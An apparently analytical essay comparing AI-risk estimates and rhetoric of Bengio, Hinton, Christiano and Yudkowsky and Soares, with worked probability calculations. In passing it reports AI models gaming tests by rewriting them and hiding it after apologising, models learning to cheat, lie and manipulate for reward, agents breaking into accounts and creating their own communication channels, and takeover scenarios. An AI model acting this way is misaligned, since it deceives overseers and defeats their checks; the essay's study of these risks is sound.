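LawZero is Bengio's attempt to build this kind of AI, but he has always said that a safe design would not be enough. In the FAQ he cited Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran ChatGPT in a loop so that it could pursue goals, as proof that anybody can turn a harmless oracle into an agent. According to the forum note, he also acknowledges in his 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI that users could easily give it goals by adding such a wrapper. His political proposals therefore have to succeed even if his technical ones do.

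His recommendations have also been fairly constant. He drew the comparison with nuclear weapons in the FAQ, and in September 2026 he told AFP that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). He still wants institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

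Bengio's main fear has shifted somewhat. The four statements of 2023 concern what a person might tell a superhuman AI to do. In the AFP interview he named autonomous AI agents as the central threat, through hacking and the manipulation of human behaviour. His tone has changed more. In 2024 he wrote that humanity might be sleepwalking, or even racing, into a fog that could hide a catastrophe. By September 2026 he was saying that humanity is "losing control" of AI, and in November CBS News quoted him as saying "We're racing towards huge dangers".

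Bengio gives no probability of catastrophe in the FAQ or the 2024 essay, although he asks readers of the FAQ for four of their own probabilities. In the essay he explains that nobody can model scientific progress and politics together the way climate scientists model the atmosphere. It is unclear whether he would still omit a number in late 2026. "We're losing control" does not include one, so a critic like Huang has no figure to attack. But it is a claim about the present, and people can check it against what AI agents do.

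## Hinton's stated probabilities and what they mean

Unlike Bengio, who asks his readers for probabilities but withholds his own, Hinton gives his whenever an interviewer asks. His "10 to 20%" has become one of the best-known figures in the debate, but he has used it for several different events and periods, and he once said that his own view was much higher.

### The record

| Date | Setting | Event | Period | Answer |
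|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS television | AI wipes out humanity | not given | "not inconceivable" |
| 2024 | recorded on video | "the existential threat" | not given | above 50% in his own view, 10–20% allowing for other people's |
| 26 December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| April 2025 | CBS television | AI takes control from people | not given | 10–20% |
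| July 2025 | public interview | catastrophe | 20 years | 20% |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| September 2026 | NDTV, India | catastrophic harm | not given | 10–20% |
| 23 October 2026 | press talk, Vienna | human extinction | not given | 10–20% |

In 2023 Hinton avoided numbers. That May, after leaving Google, he told Reuters that he did not want to devalue climate change but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Fortune, 2023). He later put the chance of a catastrophic outcome for humanity at 10%, which Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024) gives as his previous estimate.

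On Radio 4 in December 2024, the interviewer asked Hinton whether anything had changed since that one-in-ten estimate. He answered "not really, 10% to 20%". Sajid Javid, the programme's guest editor, said the figure was going up, and Hinton replied "If anything." The *Guardian* headlined its story *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). The headline fits the new range, most of which lies above 10%, but Hinton had said that little had changed.

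On *Newsnight*, Hinton was responding to somebody else's estimate. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him whether the risk of AI killing everybody within ten years was above 10%, a forecast the BBC credited to an Anthropic researcher. Srugim's *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר* reports that Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still there, put the risk at more than 10% within about a decade. According to NDTV, Hinton said that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% and that 10% seemed not unreasonable. When Derbyshire repeated this back to him, he said "Yes." He was agreeing that another researcher's estimate was sensible, which is a weaker statement than volunteering it, and he agreed only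 to 10%, not to more than 10%.

### Changes of mind and changes of question

Hinton gave the same estimate, 10 to 20%, for extinction, loss of control and catastrophe, although these are different events. People might survive a takeover by AI, so a takeover must be at least as likely as an extinction that follows from one. Catastrophic harm is broader still, because it includes disasters that people cause with AI. Separate estimates of the three would almost certainly differ. In the 2025 CBS interview, which *Fortune* reported, Hinton called his figure a "wild guess" at the chance of a takeover. This fits what he told the *Guardian* in October 2026, that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious.

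Hinton's *Newsnight* answer may not be a real increase, although it puts into ten years a risk that he had earlier spread over thirty. If the danger were the same in every decade, his earlier estimate of 10 to 20% over thirty years would come to only 3.5 to 7% per decade, below the 10% he gave on *Newsnight*. But the danger depends on when AI becomes more capable than people, and if that happens within ten years, most of the thirty-year risk may fall in the first decade.

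Hinton's overall probability of catastrophe has barely moved, but he has clearly changed his mind about when AI smarter than people might arrive. In December 2024 he said that most experts expected it at some point, probably within 20 years. The following spring he told CBS that AI with humanlike abilities could arrive in ten years or less. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that in Vienna in October 2026 he called ten years a good estimate for superintelligence and added that it could come somewhat sooner.

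Hinton's disagreement with Jensen Huang of Nvidia is also partly about dates. Huang claimed there is no chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2036 could accept that and still agree with Hinton about the decade as a whole. Hinton instead told CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody could accurately calculate the risk of a technology that had never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

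In two of the autumn interviews, Hinton put the same figure more hopefully. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reports that he told the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* that humanity's chance of survival was 80 to 90%. In Vienna he said that his number also means "that we will probably be fine if we do the right thing". This remark leaves unclear whether 10 to 20% is the risk if society does the right thing or the risk on its present course. If it is the former, the risk on the present course must be higher. If it is the latter, good policy could bring the risk well below 10%. Bengio avoids this ambiguity in his FAQ by asking for probabilities on the assumption that society makes no relevant changes. Hinton has not said which risk he means, so his number does not show how much regulation would help.

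### Why a middle figure

Hinton avoids both tiny and huge numbers mainly because nobody has a method for producing either. He told CBS in 2025 that the risk was more than 1% and less than 99%. In Vienna he contrasted deniers, who put the chance of extinction at zero, and prophets of doom, who put it at 99%, with "reasonable people like me", who say that the probability is significant.

That autumn, in an interview with the German weekly *Die Zeit* and the Viennese daily *Der Standard*, he again argued that sceptics put the risk below 1%, Yudkowsky and Soares put it above 99%, and the truth probably lies between them. He repeated his estimate of 10 to 20%, jokingly offered 11.73%, and compared the risk to a bus journey in Peru. No method exists that could justify even the first digit of 11.73%. The bus journey illustrates the size of the risk well but the choice poorly, because a nervous traveller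 can stay at home while the others board, but nobody can decline to live in a world with superintelligence.

Ignorance is a good reason to distrust both extremes, since a person needs to know a great deal about a new technology to be 99% sure of anything about it. But ignorance does not lead to Hinton's 10 to 20%, because the midpoint between 1% and 99% is 50%. The middle of the range of opinion also depends on whose estimates are counted. If everyone who says zero were left out, the middle would rise, though nothing about AI would have changed. An extreme estimate can also be correct. Yudkowsky and Soares base theirs on specific claims about how developers train AI, and only examining those claims can show whether they are overconfident.

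So Hinton must have a further reason for the lower part of the range. He gave one in 2024.

### Deferring to other people

In the 2024 recording, Hinton says "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%" and adds that he does not usually say so because other people think it is less. He calls 10 to 20% a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. He also says that humanity has "a good chance of surviving".

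Hinton did not explain how he combined the opinions, and he probably did not calculate anything. But the choice of method makes a large difference. Suppose one person puts the risk at 60%, and three others whose judgement she respects put it at 10%, 5% and 1%. The plain average of the four is 19%.

Many forecasters prefer to average *odds*, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.

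| Person | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.111 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.0526 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.0101 |

The *geometric mean* of four numbers is the fourth root of their product:

$$(1.5 \times 0.111 \times 0.0526 \times 0.0101)^{1/4} \approx 0.097$$

Odds of 0.097 correspond to a probability of 0.097 ÷ 1.097, or about 9%. One method gives twice the probability the other does from the same four opinions, and the two results span nearly all of Hinton's range.

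The plain average and the geometric mean of the odds differ because they are sensitive to different people's estimates. If the fourth person's estimate drops from 1% to 0.01%, the plain average stays close to 19%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to 3%, because on the odds scale that drop is about as large as the difference between 50% and 99%. If the first person's estimate instead rises from 60% to 99%, the plain average becomes 29% and the geometric mean of the odds becomes 22%.

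The odds method also fails when somebody is certain. Huang's zero would make the result zero whatever everyone else believed, and a single answer of 100% would make it impossible to calculate. Its users must exclude people who claim certainty or adjust their answers, which requires deciding whose opinion counts. Hinton's circle has the same problem in a milder form. "Everybody I know" includes LeCun, who thinks AI might save humanity from extinction, and many researchers who have come to share Hinton's fears, so it is not a representative sample.

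There is a good case that it is honest for Hinton to report the pooled number. A scientist who finds that equally well-informed colleagues disagree with him has some evidence that he is mistaken, and can reasonably move towards their view. On this view, 10 to 20% is what Hinton believes after taking everything into account, including his own fallibility, and "more than 50%" is only his impression of the arguments before that adjustment. The adjusted figure is more useful to a listener who wants to know what to believe.

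His wording does not quite fit this defence. Someone who had changed his mind would say that he used to think the risk was above 50%. Hinton said that he thinks it is above 50% but doesn't say so, which sounds more like a decision about what to tell people. He later told NDTV, in September 2026, that the 10 to 20% was a "gut feeling", according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. That describes his own impression, not a figure adjusted for other people's opinions. Perhaps his impression has since moved towards his colleagues' view, or perhaps he was speaking loosely on one of the two occasions.

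Hinton's number becomes misleading when other people pool it again. In the example, the person at 60% reports 19% after consulting her three friends. A journalist who then asks all four and averages their answers of 19, 10, 5 and 1 gets just under 9%. The journalist has counted the three doubters twice, which greatly reduces the influence of the fourth person's own estimate. Any survey or news report that treats Hinton's 10 to 20% as one independent expert opinion makes this mistake, and so does a government that aims for a position between his figure and LeCun's scepticism.

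Hinton's pooled figure, which combines his own estimate with other people's, is honest if he labels it as pooled. He did so in 2024, but not in the broadcasts that reached the most people. Leaving out the label makes him look further from Yudkowsky and Soares than he is. If his own estimate is still above 50%, he agrees with them that disaster is more likely than not, but differs in how much he trusts his own judgment over other people's.

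### The 2026 Hinton Lectures

In November 2026 Hinton met Paul Christiano, who was more alarmed about AI than he was. Christiano was that year's speaker at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto on AI safety that Hinton co-founded. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly and which made ChatGPT possible. He was speaking only for himself in Toronto, but he also advises the US government and founded the Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to make AI do what its makers want. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

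In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said on 9 November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk even within six to twelve months. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than a single person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

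Like Hinton, he said that nobody has a model or past cases from which to calculate the odds, and that any number is a subjective opinion. Unlike Hinton, he said what his number assumes. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the probability is much lower because he does not expect companies to go at full speed, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

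He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer kills about one Canadian in four, so his claim implies that the chance of dying in an AI accident is at least 20%. At that level, cancer would kill a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%.

According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had been more specific in September, when he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these figures personal judgements. If the added risk is spread evenly over the second and third years, the probability within 18 months is about 7%.

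Much of his argument rests on the behaviour that AI developers' training produces. Companies reward models for high scores, and the models learn to cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When trainers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed nearly the same course as a takeover would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to seize control altogether and had not come to see people as obstacles.

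In the second lecture he explained why he thinks there is so little time. Companies want AI to do the research that improves AI, and if this works, each improvement will speed up the next, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, where the share AI systems completed acceptably had risen in a year from under 2% to about 40%. He also said that AI had achieved more in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in AI research. He put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months before, though he had low confidence in the data behind the new estimate.

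Outsiders can check only part of this. Christiano complained that companies hold the crucial information. According to Infobae, he said that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. Infobae also cites the technology site Gizmodo, which remarked that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them, but thought it cynical to leave the matter there. Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board gives him a reason to take the company's side, but his lectures were bad publicity for it.

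On 11 November, the last day of the series, Hinton described how Christiano's lectures had affected him. He had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years, and thought of himself as the one who scared people. Then he heard in the lectures that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months. And that's terrifying", as Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes him. He planned to pass this on to the 27 leaders of the European Union in Dublin two days later.

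Hinton reported someone else's estimate and his fear of it, which falls short of the claim, in a social-media post reproduced by Freedom Bunker, that Christiano convinced him. Less than three weeks earlier, Hinton had called ten years a good guess. Before the lectures, Christiano told reporters there was "a real chance" that within six to 18 months there would be AI systems that humanity could hardly defeat if they chose to fight, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. This was a claim about what AI systems could do, not a prediction of a takeover within 18 months. Whether they would want to fight is a separate question, and Hinton had introduced the first lecture by saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things".

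In 2024 Hinton lowered his public estimate out of regard for colleagues who were less worried. By the same reasoning, he should also listen to a more worried colleague, Christiano, whose September estimate was 15% in three years. Accepting that figure would still be a large change for Hinton, because it implies a much higher annual risk than 10% in ten years.

### Whether his demands grew with his numbers

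Hinton's demands have grown much stronger since 2023, while his stated probability of catastrophe has stayed nearly the same. In 2023 he considered AI development inevitable, given competition between companies and between the United States and China, and hard to stop because of its medical benefits. MIT Sloan reports that he hoped only that rivals would cooperate against a shared danger. Bengio signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause, but Hinton did not.

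By December 2024 Hinton was saying that only government regulation could make large companies do more research on safety. In 2025 he asked them to devote about a third of their computing power to it, according to TechSpot. That October he joined Bengio in signing a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. His stated probability was still 10 to 20% at that time.

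In September 2026 Hinton told NDTV that AI had reached the point where its development should slow down. He cited AI agents that had just broken into other people's accounts and set up their own means of communication, rather than a new estimate of the odds. In October he compared industry self-regulation to letting tobacco companies write the health warnings on their packets, Infobae reports. According to 24 Chasa, he told Channel 4 News that governments should not allow recursive self-improvement without strict rules and reliable safeguards, and he rejected the argument that the West must press on to stay ahead of China.

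These demands have changed with events and the approaching date rather than with Hinton's stated probability, as one would expect if he uses the number mainly to convey that the risk is serious. Nobody could have worked them out from the number, because he has called both for more safety research and for a ban while giving the same estimate of 10 to 20%.

In Vienna, Hinton renewed his call to regulate AI like medicines. He told the *Guardian* that he wanted a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require companies to show convincing statistical evidence that a new model does more good than harm before releasing it. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports that he compared today's practice with the sale of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Like Bengio, he wants developers to carry the burden of proof. But drug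 trials work because researchers can give a medicine to thousands of patients and count the harm. They could do much the same for a model's bad advice, or for its help to hackers in a test. They can't do this for the loss of human control, and Hinton repeatedly insists that nobody can estimate that risk. A regulator that required statistics on it could never approve an advanced model, while one that didn't would be approving models based only on their smaller risks.

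## MIRI's case for high confidence and blunt speech

Hinton distrusts any estimate near 99% because AI smarter than people has no precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that there is no precedent, but they think people can be nearly sure how something will end without knowing how it will get there. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares gave the example of a six-year-old playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Anyone can predict that Carlsen will win, but it is much harder to predict what the board will look like just before he does.

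### The thesis and its condition

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly today's understanding of how AI works, as quoted in Lawfare.

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. They do not claim that this is bound to happen, and most of Soares's hope rests on people deciding to back off. Nor do they think safe superintelligence is impossible. Soares compares today's developers to alchemists in the year 1100 trying to turn lead into gold in a world where everybody dies if they fail. Modern physicists can turn lead into gold with a nuclear reactor, so the goal is achievable, but it would be a mistake to ask the alchemists for their best plan and try it.

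The phrase "anything remotely like" leaves open how much the methods would have to change. Soares says things might go well if somebody invented a far more comprehensible kind of AI, but he adds that he expected the problem to be hard even when such a technology still seemed possible.

The thesis also includes no dates. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky say they are worried about future AI and do not know when it will arrive. Soares says he could tell a story in which less than two years are left and another in which twelve years are left, and that people should start preparing either way.

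They do not mean the title as a claim of complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might still save the friend, perhaps leaving them paralysed, but nobody would include that in the warning. They give disaster a "very high probability" if governments do not intervene. Others have given numbers for this, such as Hinton's "99%".

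### Why they think ignorance points to disaster

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against Hinton's approach of looking for the truth between the extremes. Their example is a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One novelist could invent hundreds of stories that lead to this outcome, and another could invent hundreds that do not, but nobody would conclude that the truth lies in the middle. The outcome is so specific that it will not happen unless something powerful steers towards it. They think a future in which superintelligent AI keeps people alive and well is similarly specific, because most of the goals an AI could end up with are bad for people. They conclude that if nobody can choose an AI's goals, uncertainty about them is a reason to expect disaster.

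Their argument therefore depends on the claim that training does not determine an AI's goals. Soares says developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. They write the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters to fit the data, but they do not understand the result well enough to find and remove unwanted behaviour. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet and fatty food, because such food kept them healthy in their environment. Once people could make whatever food they liked, the same taste led them to eat things that made them ill. Similarly, selection for having many children produced people who invented birth control.

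Soares thinks the helpfulness of present chatbots does not show what they care about. Similarly, early humans would have behaved the same way whether they cared about having descendants or only about things that happened to produce descendants. He looks instead at cases where chatbots go wrong. When asked whether to encourage a psychotic user's belief that he is the chosen one, chatbots say no, but some have done it anyway in long conversations. Soares also recalls an Anthropic model that rewrote the tests for its own programs to make them easier to pass. When users caught it, it apologised, then did it again and hid it better.

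Soares argues that strange goals would lead to human extinction through *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. An AI with strange goals and the ability to build its own industry would gain from using more land, energy and sunlight, and people would die as a side effect, as ants do under a skyscraper. He does not think it would help much if the AI cared a little about people. Humans were somewhat fond of wolves, but over time bred them into dogs, which suited human preferences better.

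### One chance to get it right

Engineers usually solve hard problems by making mistakes and correcting them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work with the first AI capable of killing everyone, because a mistake would leave nobody to correct it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the problem with cases in which experts prepared carefully and still failed.

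NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander lost contact and engineers could not correct the mistake. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked and accumulated during eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not have reproduced those conditions exactly.

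Developers can run thousands of experiments on weaker models and still face a new situation the first time a model is strong enough to defeat humans. France's experience in 1940 illustrates this reply to people who say that developers will get many tries. Although French soldiers had many chances to win a skirmish, France had only one chance to prepare for that war. French planners had built the Maginot Line of forts along much of their border and expected a German attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, enough time to move troops there. The Germans got through too quickly for that.

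So the problem need not be extraordinarily hard to be fatal. The forum post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* supposes that making AI safe is no harder than inventing a steam engine. Early engineers who forgot the brakes might have killed a driver, but a comparable omission in superintelligence would kill everyone. The risk also grows with the number of possible omissions. If developers have to get ten separate things right on their first attempt, with an 80% chance at each, their chance of getting all ten right is about 11%.

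### Can argument alone support such confidence?

Paul Christiano, the 2026 Hinton lecturer, criticised the "one chance" argument in 2022. He accepted that there might be a first critical attempt, but said Yudkowsky often moved from that to the claim that people can learn nothing useful beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot from trial and error on weaker systems. The essay on irretrievability replies that earlier lessons also helped NASA, and that the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them, but that they were not enough.

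The examples support a high risk, but they do not obviously support near certainty. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years before its fatal update. The essay attributes such successes to the extreme caution of good aerospace engineers, and it rates AI companies far below them, closer to alchemists. Much of the confidence therefore comes from a judgement that AI companies understand little and work carelessly, which could change if the companies did. Christiano has become much more worried since 2022, but his "coin flip" for AI development at full speed is still far below 99%.

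He has also challenged the comparison with evolution, because developers can look ahead and natural selection cannot. If careful people bred an intelligent animal for friendliness, checking each generation, he thinks they could plausibly keep it friendly until it was far more capable than humans are now. Soares's example of the dog can support either side, since breeders changed wolves drastically to suit themselves but also got animals that are reliably fond of people.

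The argument from the many ways to fail has a similar weakness. In *Counting arguments and AI*, the blogger segyges points out that this reasoning would seem to rule out things that work, such as the autocorrect on a phone. There are far more wrong suggestions than right ones, but autocorrect does not pick at random, and training does not pick goals at random either. The purple whale comparison holds only if nothing is steering towards a good outcome, and developers are trying to steer. Soares answers that trying is different from succeeding. The disagreement is therefore about how well training works, and counting the possible outcomes cannot settle it.

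In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, doubted that advanced AI must pursue goals relentlessly and that a small mismatch between its values and people's must be fatal. She argued that image generators learn from examples what a human face looks like, and do not leave out the nose, so advanced AI might learn human values equally well. The psychosis cases suggest an answer, though Soares did not offer them as a reply to Grace. A chatbot can describe the right behaviour accurately and still do something else, so learning what people value is different from acting on it. But the cases don't show that this gap must grow until it is fatal, which is the part Grace questions.

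The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to the confidence itself in a 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, and he thinks the people who spend the most time finding and spreading arguments for doom are mostly people who already find them convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to judge the arguments on their merits, regardless of anyone's pessimism. This is good advice, but it does not fully answer Sempere, because an argument can look sound to everyone who has examined it and still contain a mistake.

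Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 99% likely if the argument is sound and 20% likely if it has a hidden flaw. If she is 80% sure it is sound, her overall estimate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 83%. To reach 98%, she would have to be almost 99% sure that the argument has no serious flaw. Few people can be that sure of any argument about a technology that does not exist yet. An 83% chance of everyone dying is still alarming, though, so Sempere's objection weakens the certainty of the book's title more than its case for alarm.

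Academic philosophers have also examined parts of the argument. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power under many different goals. He criticises, among others, a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of telling stories that no evidence could refute. They have an obvious motive, since critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world, but the charge deserves an answer. Soares had addressed a similar complaint on Clearer Thinking. He imagined a country that tests whether a candidate for dictator would be benevolent by making him the mock dictator of a small village for a week. An ambitious tyrant and a kind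 man would both behave well, so the test cannot tell them apart. Soares thinks it is unfair to demand an experiment from him when the world may not provide a good one.

That is reasonable for good behaviour under observation. But Soares also counts bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests, as evidence for his view, so the absence of bad behaviour has to count against it. Suppose researchers who look hard for disturbing cases have a 90% chance of finding them if AI systems have strange goals, and a 40% chance if they don't. Finding such cases would multiply the odds of strange goals by 2.25, and finding none would divide the odds by six. Soares expects that developers may eventually hide the problems where most people can't see them. His view is still open to evidence, but the more he expects hidden problems, the less a clean record can change his mind.

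### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

Many careful people get much lower numbers by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, as Bengio's four-event formula does. About ten years ago Yudkowsky called the error he saw in such estimates the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Most people are reluctant to say 98% about anything uncertain, so they give each step something like 80%, which sounds generous. Five such steps come to 33% and ten come to 11%, so an author who wants a low number can get one by adding steps.

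Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, which people often forget. If the first four steps in an AI takeover scenario have happened, the world has turned out to be much more dangerous than expected, and the fifth step should seem more likely than it did at the start. A single chain of steps also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways.

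Soares raised this problem in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had estimated in April 2021 that the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 was about 5%. His shorter version of the argument has three premises:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
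2. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
3. The power-seeking systems will disempower humanity.

Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he suspected that he had still gone too low. He also allowed for surprises that would make one of the premises false but still end in catastrophe. Most of his hope lay in the chance that the first premise was false and people had more time than he expected. If people do build such systems by 2070, his other two figures imply a 90% chance of catastrophe. This is the figure to compare with the book's thesis, which also assumes that somebody builds them.

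The gap between Carlsmith and Soares is too large to come only from reluctance to say 95%. If three steps carry equal weight, each must be about 37% likely for the total to be 5%, and nobody who considers a step almost certain would put it at 37% out of modesty. Soares wrote that the difference was large enough to imply a real disagreement about AI. Carlsmith accepted that long chains of steps can mislead, and had added the shorter version partly for that reason. But he warned that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold.

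The same habit can also exaggerate the danger. A pessimist who lists ten things that developers must get right, and gives them an 80% chance at each, concludes that humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving, while an optimist who lists ten things that must go wrong, at 80% each, concludes that the chance of catastrophe is about 11%. The result depends on who chose the steps. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from many separate ways to fail therefore needs the same check as Carlsmith's, which is whether the steps are really separate or whether developers who can solve the first few problems can probably solve the rest.

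### The claim about speech

Whether disaster is nearly certain is a separate question from how to talk about it. In his review of the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander notes that MIRI and its more moderate allies both believe what they say, and that each also thinks its own message works better with the public. The moderates want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks people are tired of evasive language and might respond to a clear case.

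Soares made MIRI's case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published about two and a half months before the book. He argues that people read social cues very well and copy a speaker's attitude to what she is saying. If she sounds ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone, they will treat the idea as shameful, but they are more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He says she can also point out that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share the concern, and ask dismissive listeners what they know that those people don't.

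Soares uses "courage" to mean stating the real concern plainly, which he says is compatible with being polite and with telling a senator he is free to disagree. In most of his examples of cowardice, the speaker changes the subject. Someone who fears superintelligence talks instead about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, or says the risk deserves attention even if it is very small, when she thinks it is large.

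The last example comes close to Bengio's argument that the stakes are so high that even an unlikely event demands attention. One commenter on the post said this argument often fails because people regularly hear that they should worry about unlikely events with enormous consequences, and have learned to ignore such warnings without doing any calculation. On Clearer Thinking, Soares gave Hinton's lowered public estimate as an example of understatement. He suspects that many people understate their concern in this way, and that they become more cautious when they hear each other's cautious figures.

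He does not ask everyone to agree with him about the odds. In the comments he said that someone who puts the risk fairly low, because they expect humanity to come to its senses, should still say that humanity is now heading for disaster. Another commenter thought a person could be just as direct about a weaker claim, such as that the threat is real and society should do much more about it. By that standard, Bengio speaks bluntly when he says "We're losing control" and that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe, even though he is uncertain about the odds.

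### The evidence for blunt speech

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years. The guests had underestimated what they could say to him. But he was worried before they arrived, so the story does not show that blunt speech changes anyone's mind. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected in the comments that the story is evidence about which beliefs are well received, and little evidence about how to express them.

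Soares's other evidence is the advance praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. They also received solid endorsements from most of the people with only a slight connection to them, a group that included the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction answered, and that most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public.

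Five out of seven is an impressive result, and Soares had not expected it. But he has nothing to compare it with, because nobody asked seven similar people to endorse a more cautious book. Some of those who responded mainly said that people should be discussing the issue, which someone can believe without thinking that everyone will die. The refusals also matter, since elected officials are the people MIRI most needs to persuade. People who agree to read a manuscript on AI danger are probably more interested in the subject than the public is.

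Shlegeris attributed the change in Washington's attitudes almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before releases by OpenAI (its o3 model) and the Chinese company DeepSeek caused alarm in Washington. He credited blunt speakers with much of the change since then. Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a failed Californian AI bill, drew opposite lessons from its defeat, and Soares admits that the defeat did not settle their argument. The friend was impressed by the endorsements, but pointed out that success in 2025 does not show that blunt speech would have worked in 2023.

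One commenter, who had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI, had changed his mind. He had expected people who joined because of other complaints about AI to become concerned about extinction later. PauseAI shared its material with a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI and got no response. Its campaigns on copyright did little better. He now thinks the threat of extinction should be at the centre of everything such a group does. His account supports Soares on what to talk about, but it comes from a single organisation, which may have been bad at talking to artists.

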